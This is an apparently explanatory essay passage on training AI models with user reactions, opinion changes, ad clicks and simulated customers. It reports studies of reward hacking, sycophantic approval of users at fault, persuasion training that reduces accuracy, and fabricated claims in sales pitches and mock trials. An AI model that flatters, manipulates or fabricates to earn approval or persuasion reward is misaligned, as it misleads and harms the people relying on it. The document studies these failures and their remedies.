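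The models also learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The aggressive version overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish it said goodbye over and over. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their messages with a question about half as often as the baseline did. Some of the questions they dropped were empty offers of further help. But if the accountant has not mentioned her rent, an adviser may help her most by asking about it instead of saying a warm goodbye.

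Goodbyes were the most visible trick but probably explain little of the gain. If each extra goodbye was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, the increase from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent of messages would add about 21 hearts per million, out of the 280 the aggressive version gained. Most of the rest presumably came from its more cheerful tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. P[Love] was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers, so Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals.

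They suggest rewarding hearts only on answers that score high on helpfulness. This would probably stop the pointless goodbyes, since annotators can see that a farewell is out of place. It would be less effective against an encouraging answer to the accountant if annotators also found that answer helpful.

### Hearts and people who come back

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with users returning to the assistant. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were active between 8 and 14 days later, controlling for how many prompts they had sent and how often they had generated images. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of returning. The same increase was associated with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 per cent lower odds for thumbs-down.

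This does not show that hearts make people return. Someone who is enthusiastic about new technology may both leave hearts and come back, however good the answers are. The aggressive version raised the share of messages with hearts by 0.028 percentage points. Even if the measured link were entirely causal, that increase would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02 per cent.

Return visits are also an imperfect measure of whether advice helped. If the accountant gets a clear answer, tests her idea at a weekend market and decides to keep her job, she may have no reason to ask again. If the answer leaves her anxious, she may be back every evening. A developer who rewarded return visits would count the second outcome as the success. Return visits carry some information, since people abandon tools they find useless, but they are better evidence of whether a product is worth opening than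 of whether its advice was right.

Return visits would also be hard to turn into a reward. Han and colleagues warn that signals that arrive late, or have little to do with any particular answer, are much harder to model than hearts. This is the credit-assignment problem again, since a return visit may follow fifty answers and depend on a holiday or a rival product. OpenAI faces the same difficulty in keeping its promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

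### Ratings of conversations that may mislead people

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has examined what its own users reward with a thumbs up. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people hand over to the model their moral judgements or decisions that depend on their values. In one pattern, the model wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending them, and the users returned for each next step.

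Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers then ran a classifier on more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

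Sharma and colleagues note that a rating applies to a whole conversation, so it does not show which answer people liked. They add that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, that people who leave ratings are not typical users, and that the classifier makes mistakes. The definition of disempowerment is also a problem. In a related test, a direct answer to someone who asks the model to make a value judgement counts as disempowering, while turning the question back to the person does not. "Keep your job for now" could therefore be flagged even if it is excellent advice, and some of the high ratings may only show that users like direct answers.

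The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. Ratings were again above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted on the model's advice or adopted its judgements in ways that seemed not to be their own. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". These ratings were low partly because the researchers often identified such cases by the regret that users expressed. The contrast is still consistent with people giving lower ratings when they have already noticed the harm. The accountant will not notice a mistake about her café's prospects until long after she has rated the advice.

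### Experiments on flattering advice

Ratings from ordinary use cannot show how flattery affects people, because nobody randomly assigns users to flattering or critical advisers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, randomly assigned participants in two experiments described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The version published in *Science* (2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants in the United States.

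They began by measuring how often 11 models side with users. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. In an example quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

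In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat each participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

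Approval made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. On seven-point scales, those who discussed their own conflict with the approving model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger for people who read about imagined conflicts. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

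In the live conversations, people also rated the approving replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this stated intention, and Cheng and colleagues did not track whether people came to rely on the model. Telling readers that an AI had written a reply lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

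The experiments compared approving advisers with disapproving ones. The researchers explain that they didn't include a neutral adviser because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, and a fair-minded adviser might be rated less than half a point below a flatterer in quality. For the live conversations, the researchers chose ambiguous disputes and had no independent verdict on who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The harm is clearer in the imagined conflicts, where the human consensus was that the person was at fault.

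Even so, a reward based on these ratings would push a model in the wrong direction whenever the user was at fault. The difference is only half a point on a seven-point scale, but its effect would build up over repeated rounds of training.

Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from content and found that people's judgments of the conflict depended on whether the reply approved of their actions. A warm, chatty style had no significant effect. If training on hearts changes only tone, as most of Meta's evidence suggests, it may do less damage than the goodbyes imply. But Han and colleagues did not report how often their models endorsed users' decisions, and the gains were greatest in subjects such as relationships, where endorsement matters most.

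### Why developers still want users' reactions

Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of the public. An annotator may admire a thorough plan for the café that is useless to the accountant because it ignores the childcare she mentioned earlier. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user can often recognise a broken link, a misread question or a needless refusal without waiting to see the results of the advice. Thumbs-down reactions are therefore probably more informative about advice than thumbs-up reactions, although a user may also give a thumbs-down to advice that is true but unwelcome.

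Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer a mode trained for long-term well-being. They consider the objection that preference training should remain the default because it produces assistants that are easy to use and not confrontational. An adviser that moralises may lose its users, and then it can't help them. Anderson and colleagues accept this objection for general use and ask only for an additional mode that people can choose.

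*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some developers use reactions more cautiously than Meta's heart experiment did. It describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. It kept only the predictors for continuing and for thumbs-up, and used them only to help select answers for the model to imitate. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons, because reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering. Nie and colleagues call how to use reactions effectively in reinforcement learning an open research question.

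Relying on annotators did not prevent over-optimisation. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on users' prompts, while successful versions had win rates between 50 and 65 per cent. On the company's internal prompts, version 12's win rate was 43.7 per cent. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. The team has since tried to keep new versions' win rates below 65 per cent, and treats a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts as a warning.

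Meta could find that limit because its goal was engagement, which it could measure in a week-long A/B test. Engagement is a defensible goal for a product meant largely as entertainment. A developer training a model to give advice has no such test, because a week is too short to show whether the café was a good idea.

Anthropic's study offers some further support for putting a trained preference model between users' reactions and the assistant. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the preference model did not reproduce the bias in users' thumb ratings, but it did not correct the problem either.

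Anderson and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to send people voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models and then, if the answers prove valid, to train them. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that few people may reply, that those who do may be unrepresentative, and that collecting such records could become intrusive. With a later follow-up, the accountant could at least judge the advice after seeing some of its consequences, but still wouldn't know what would have happened otherwise.

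## Measured changes of opinion in political conversations

A heart on an answer shows that someone liked it. For little extra cost, a developer could instead ask whether the answer changed the person's mind. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021) argued that persuasion is easier to train than correct explanation, because a developer can reward persuasion just by asking people whether the model persuaded them, but needs experts to check whether explanations are correct. Barnes estimated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. If an expert charged $100 and took an hour to check one explanation, the same sum would pay for only a million checks.

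Barnes also called people's immediate reports "not an ideal reward signal", because they are short-term and people may not believe what they say. She doubted that a short conversation with an untrusted party could easily change important decisions, since people have probably evolved some resistance to manipulation. Researchers have since trained a reward model on changes of opinion, and others have measured how long such changes last.

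### A control group for opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, carried out the work with several universities. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked to one of 19 language models, which had instructions to argue for that position, and rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A randomly chosen control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is

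average later opinion with persuasion − average later opinion without it.

The control group matters because opinions can drift for reasons other than the model, such as people thinking harder the second time they are asked. If the control group moves from 50 to 52 and the group that talked to the model moves from 50 to 61, the model's effect is 9 points, not 11.

Hackenburg and colleagues then turned these measurements into a reward by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of the conversations to predict, from the dialogue so far, how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies in one experiment and 20 in another, and the reward model picked one, as in best-of-N selection.

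The researchers also tried imitation, training open models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues.

| Method | Models | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies | Open (Llama 3.1) | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitation of successful dialogues | Open (Llama 3.1) | +0.26 points, not significant | +4.89 points |
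| Reward model picks replies | Leading commercial models | +0.63 points | – |

With the reward model, the smaller Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched the effect of a much larger commercial model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain on commercial models was close to zero in one experiment and 0.80 points in the other. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may vary less, which gives the reward model less varied options to choose from.

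Imitation may have failed because people differ in how easily they change their minds. The most successful dialogues will include many ordinary arguments that happened to reach persuadable people. The reward model also learned from dialogues that failed, so it had a better chance of distinguishing how persuasive an argument was from how persuadable the listener was.

### Why accuracy fell

The reward did not depend on whether the model's claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to score the accuracy of each one. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across all the claims, 81 per cent counted as accurate.

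Selecting for persuasion lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points on the open models, and other changes that made models more persuasive came with larger drops. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

The researchers think the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. Across their experiments, the most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and selection by the reward model added about one claim per conversation. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive either. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the research, suggests that a model making more and more claims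 may eventually run out of reliable facts.

In the test with made-up information, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a small benefit from lying. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since added support for the by-product account. In its experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

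If false claims persuade people as well as true ones, rewarding persuasion neither encourages nor discourages lying. A developer should be able to filter out false claims without losing much persuasive effect, but has to pay for that filter separately, because the people whose opinions determine the reward don't notice the errors.

### What remains after months

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants for their opinions again after a month. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. They did not run this follow-up on conversations in which the reward model chose the replies, so nobody knows whether the extra 2.32 points lasted.

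The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for longer and compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. They gave the humans more support and incentive to do well than many tests against human performance do. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and could win bonuses of up to 1,000 pounds. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

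Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The immediate measurement therefore correctly showed which group had the larger effect, but it greatly overestimated the lasting effect of both.

A developer might instead reward the model based on people's opinions ten months later. If individual opinions are just as noisy by then, measuring an effect of 1.9 points with the same relative precision as one of 12.9 points takes about 46 times as many people. The developer would also have to wait that long for the results and would have no later opinion from anyone who didn't reply.

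People forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so a change of opinion that fades does not show that the original advice was bad. A brief change of mind can still do harm. If an encouraging answer makes the accountant confident about her café for a week and she signs a five-year lease on the third day, she will still be bound by the lease after her confidence fades.

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk about AISI's research, describes a month-long trial in which 3,500 people talked to models designed to seek a relationship with users to varying degrees. People came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. Gausen warns that training on short-term preferences could select for features that harm people later.

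### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified assistant for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

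Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey item as a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500. On that measure, the open conversation produced a shift of 21 percentage points, while the covert argument produced a shift of 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

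Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to the platform to encourage economic topics. Adjusting for this raises the estimated effect only to 0.068. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to raise the subject received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up.

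Timing explains some of the remaining difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, while many of the covert messages were weeks old by the time of measurement. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as those in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, still roughly four times the covert effect.

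These results are reassuring about secret political campaigns run through a chatbot's instructions, but less so about advice. The accountant brings up the café herself, wants a long answer and may come back to the subject every evening, so her conversations would resemble the single open conversation more than the covert mentions. However, she would know far more about her own plans than most people know about basic income.

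People in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it, though they trusted and used it about as much as others did. Opinion change and user approval, both easy to collect as training signals, can therefore conflict, and a model that pushed its users hard enough to earn a large persuasion reward might lose some of their approval. However, when Velez and colleagues tested an open reward model trained to predict which replies people prefer, it scored covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages.

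### From opinions to actions

A reward for changing opinions may also be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models encourage people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing.

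With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate link remains possible. But other evidence from the same experiments suggests a real difference. Instructions to focus on information about the issue were among the most effective at changing opinions and the least effective at producing signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did.

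An answer could therefore raise the accountant's confidence from 40 to 65 without bringing her any closer to signing a lease. If she were already at 80, an answer could get her to sign without changing her opinion. A developer who measured only opinions would reward the first answer and miss the second, even though the second affects her life far more.

Rewarding an AI model for changing what people do would not ensure that the change lasts. In the comparison with professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. The AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7. When participants got a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. This may not matter to a charity, which keeps the original gifts, but it should matter to an adviser, because a client who acts on brief enthusiasm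 has to live with the result.

### When a changed mind is a fair measure

Any reward for changing opinions has to specify which direction of change counts. Suppose answer *a* moves the accountant from 40 to 65 and answer *b* moves her from 40 to 20. If the developer rewards movement towards the café, *a* scores higher. If the developer rewards movement in whichever direction the answer argues, *a* still scores higher, by 25 points to 20, but only because it changes her opinion more. Both rewards would give zero to an excellent answer that left her at 40 with a much clearer idea of what to find out next.

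An AI system rewarded for how far it changes people's political opinions earns the same reward for moving them 10 points towards a policy as for moving them 10 points away from it, though at most one of these changes can improve their opinions. Averaged over both sides of every issue, skill at persuasion doesn't improve opinions unless it works better for the side that is right.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false. With the standard GPT-4o, arguing for a theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. The difference in size could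 be due to chance. A reward for changing opinions would therefore score the two kinds of conversation almost equally. A reward based on participants' ratings would favour the conversations that promoted conspiracies, because participants rated the arguments in them as stronger and more informative.

Arguing against a conspiracy theory had more effect than arguing for it in two respects. In an experiment with a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. In a later experiment, participants also wrote social media posts and said how likely they were to share them. Hearing the case against a theory changed what they would post far more than hearing the case for it did. What people will say in public may therefore be a somewhat better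 signal than what they believe in private. This may be true only of conspiracy theories, though, since sharing one can damage a person's reputation, unlike praising a friend's café plan.

A change of mind is a fair measure of advice when someone already knows which belief is right. If the accountant thinks she can ignore sales tax, an answer that changes her mind has helped her, and a control group can show how much of the change came from the answer. A developer can also measure knowledge directly, as AISI did during one country's election. It found that AI models did not yet appear to be driving belief in misinformation. But nobody knows whether she should open the café at all, so a change in her opinion on that question measures only the model's influence.

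### Penalising persuasive wrong answers

One proposal would use the questions that do have known answers to correct the incentive. The developer trains the model on people's approval as usual, but turns approval into a penalty whenever the answer is provably wrong. If A is the share of people an answer convinces, the reward is +A for a right answer and −A for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability p then expects

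A × (2p − 1).

This is better than rewarding A alone, because convincing people of something probably false now reduces the model's reward. But whenever p is above one half, the model still gains by being as convincing as possible, so even a model that is only 60 per cent sure does best by sounding certain. Making the penalty four times as large would raise the threshold to 80 per cent, but the incentive would still be all-or-nothing.

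A better version would reward the accuracy of what the reader ends up believing. Let b be the probability the reader gives to a claim after the conversation, and let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. With a reward of

−(b − y)²,

the model's expected reward is highest when b equals p. A model that is 60 per cent sure does best by leaving the reader 60 per cent sure. Forecasters have long used this rule to score predictions. It would require asking people for probabilities instead of approval, which is only slightly more work.

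None of these persuasion experiments trained a model in either way. The closest evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, who instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of arguing for conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the effect of arguing against them stayed about the same. Some of the fall came from conversations in which the model ended up not arguing for the theory, but the effect also shrank in the others. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and lowered belief by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised it by 16 to 23 points. A capable model can therefore be much more persuasive for the truth than against it, although the experiment does not show what in GPT-5.2's training caused this.

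The remaining 4.6 points matter for advice because GPT-4o could still mislead people with mostly accurate claims, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A penalty on false conclusions would discourage this for conspiracy theories, because the developer knows the conclusion is false. For the café, the developer can check only the individual claims. A penalty on false claims would discourage inventing a figure for new cafés' profits, but not describing five thriving cafés and none that closed.

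The proposal therefore depends on whether honesty learned on checkable questions carries over to questions that can't be checked. There is some reason to hope it does, because when Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models' wrong answers also misled judges less often. But a model could also learn to recognise which questions the developer can check, and be careful on those and persuasive on the rest. A developer could look for this by asking the model about real past business decisions, without telling it the outcomes, and comparing how strongly it argued for the ventures that failed and the ones that survived.

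## Sales text trained on real clicks and on simulated customers

A change in someone's opinion is a poor guide to what they will do, so a developer might prefer to reward action directly. Online advertising makes this easy because platforms record every view and click. An advertisement is also a kind of advice, from an adviser who profits if the reader follows it. Developers have trained language models to write sales text using real people's clicks as a reward, and also using the choices of customers simulated by another language model.

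### Advertisements that differ only in their text

Suppose the accountant has opened her café and wants to advertise it on Facebook. She writes a sentence or two, and Meta's Text Generation tool suggests other versions. She can use, edit or ignore them, and run up to five versions at once. Meta first trained the model behind this tool to imitate rewritten advertisements. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues then trained it further on clicks and named the result AdLlama (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

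The click rate, the share of views that lead to a click, depends on much more than wording. Restaurants and estate agents get different rates whatever they write. To isolate the effect of wording, Jiang and colleagues used records from an older Meta feature that lets advertisers write several texts for one advertisement. The image, title and targeting stay the same, so a difference in click rate should come from the text. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, and built about 7 million pairs, labelling the text with the higher click rate as the better one.

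Thousands of similar people can see each version of an advertisement, which removes most of the counterfactual problem. The comparison is still imperfect, because Meta's delivery system shows versions that do well more often and may show different versions to somewhat different people. Chance also affects which version appears better. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent and get 2,000 views each, the better one will have the higher measured rate only about 64 per cent of the time.

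The reward model gives each text y for an advertisement x a score r(x, y). The probability that the first text outperforms the second is then

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. Because only the difference between two texts for the same advertisement counts, the model gains nothing by learning that restaurants get more clicks than estate agents. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to predict each text's click rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. The likely reason is that most of the variation in click rates lies between advertisements, as it lay between questions in Landesberg's test.

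The finished reward model picked the better text in about 57 per cent of new pairs. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 with the recorded click rates. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some of the recorded winners won by luck.

Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × (distance from the imitation model) − α × (length of y).

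The distance is again the KL divergence. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long. Even so, the reward kept rising after the texts started to become repetitive or irrelevant, which is over-optimisation. To decide which version of the model to keep, the researchers used a small number of human preferences and a second reward model trained on different data. The human check was a sensible addition because the second reward model could share any error common to all click records.

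### Ten weeks on Facebook

From February to April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 per cent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent of views (p = 0.03). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 1 per cent to about 13 per cent, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Dividing each group's total clicks by its total views gives a larger difference, with 3.04 per cent for the imitation model and 3.44 per cent for AdLlama.

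The trial measured the effect of offering the tool to advertisers, who could still reject every suggestion. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more variations, but not more advertisements. Extra variations give the delivery system more to choose from, so part of the gain may come from the number of texts and not their quality. Even so, a reward model that beat guessing by only seven points was good enough to train a model whose texts attracted more clicks from real people.

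A later system for search advertisements also did well in a live test, which covered more than 140,000 advertisers. *Interactor* (2026) reports that training a model to write descriptions raised advertising revenue by 0.74 per cent (confidence interval 0.13 to 1.40). Human raters gave more of its descriptions the top grade.

### What a click leaves out

Most advertisers want sales, and Jiang and colleagues describe the click rate as a proxy for the share of views that end in a purchase. They used clicks because purchases were too rare to learn from. At a click rate of 3 per cent, 2,000 views bring about 60 clicks. If one click in 30 leads to a purchase, the same views bring two purchases, and a text that brings three may have done so by chance. Measuring purchases with the same relative precision would take about 30 times as many views. Some developers still try to learn from purchases. *RELATE*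 (2026) describes a system whose reward combines the quality and diversity of advertisements with their conversion rate, which counts purchases or whatever other action the advertiser wants.

Rewarding purchases would serve the accountant better as an advertiser, but it would not protect her customers. Suppose the model writes that her café is two minutes from the station when it is fifteen. People who click, and even people who walk there and buy a coffee, would raise the reward whether or not they were glad they came. Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views, and the numbers of advertisements and variations, but did not report whether the texts were accurate or whether buyers were satisfied. The accountant has to approve each text and could catch the exaggeration, but she also profits from it, at least until bad reviews put customers off.

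### Twenty simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained their models without a real audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to write persuasive text that stayed faithful to the source.

In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for each product. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then simulated 20 customers, each with a different short biography. Each simulated customer commented on the two pitches and chose one. The paper prints two of the biographies, both of film characters: Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

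El and Zou trained models on these reactions in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the pitch that the majority chose, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to imitate both. In the other method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each customer had thought. It minimised

−log P(winning pitch) − Σ log P(thoughts of customer i),

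where P is the probability the model gives to a text and the sum runs over all 20 customers. A vote shows only which pitch won, whereas a comment might reveal that the customer liked the part about battery life and found the opening pushy.

The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 products and tested them on 1,024 others. After training with either text feedback or rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained version's in about 56 per cent of simulated choices. Qwen's hardly improved. In the other two tasks, both models gained between 2 and 8 percentage points. Text feedback did slightly better on average, but not for every model and task.

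El and Zou also checked one of these results with people. They showed 38 paid participants pairs of pitches, one from Llama before training and one from Llama after text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), almost as often as the simulated customers did. The reported p-value of 0.00016 is too small, because its calculation assumes that all 925 choices were independent, when each person made about 25 and all the choices concerned the same 49 pairs. The result still gives some support for using simulated audiences, though it covers only one model and one task, and the participants didn't buy anything.

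### How much misrepresentation increased

El and Zou had GPT-4o check the texts for misrepresentation and other problems. "Disinformation" here means a number that does not appear in the source. "Populism" means charged phrases such as "take back", which are not necessarily false. The table gives the share of texts with each problem.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
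|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
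| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The paper's summary gives relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. Its 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more pitches in every thousand. Even that increase is doubtful, because the figures are averages over three runs of the GPT-4o check and only one run showed any change. In the other two, the check flagged 2.54 per cent of pitches both before and after training.

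Other increases are more convincing. The rate of invented numbers in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, and the three runs gave similar results. But in Llama's posts the rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent, even though those posts also became more popular with the simulated audience.

In one of the paper's examples, the untrained model wrote a pitch for a watch case without mentioning its material. After text feedback, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description does not mention silicone. Inventions like this cannot explain why Llama's pitches became more popular. If every additional pitch flagged for misrepresentation had won all its comparisons instead of half, the win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 points, but it rose by almost 6 points. A developer could therefore have discarded the flagged pitches and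 kept nearly all of the gain. This fits the evidence from political conversations that inaccuracy is more a by-product of persuasion than its cause. However, the check may have missed vaguer exaggerations, which could have helped more.

The side effects also depended on who the simulated customers were. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by random combinations of age, sex, education, income, and urban or rural home. The trained models again became more popular, but the problems increased in 13 of 20 comparisons, down from 18 with the biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose in every comparison with both audiences. With the demographic audience, encouragement of unsafe acts and disinformation on social media each fell in three of four comparisons.

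### Training harder against a simulated listener

El and Zou's training was mild, since it involved only choosing the better of two pitches and going through the data once. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger optimization. It drew on historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor, a larger one played a juror, and the reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's belief that the accused was guilty.

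Against a stubborn juror who began at 10 per cent, the average rise grew from 49 to 86 percentage points over 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a nutritionist advising a patient, a role they had never trained for.

In these trials, fabrication and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, though logical argument was also associated with it. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such advantage for false claims in political conversations with people. A juror played by a language model may be easier to fool than a person, or invented evidence may matter more in a trial than in a political conversation. If simulated listeners are easier to fool, training against them teaches a model to lie more than training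 against people would.

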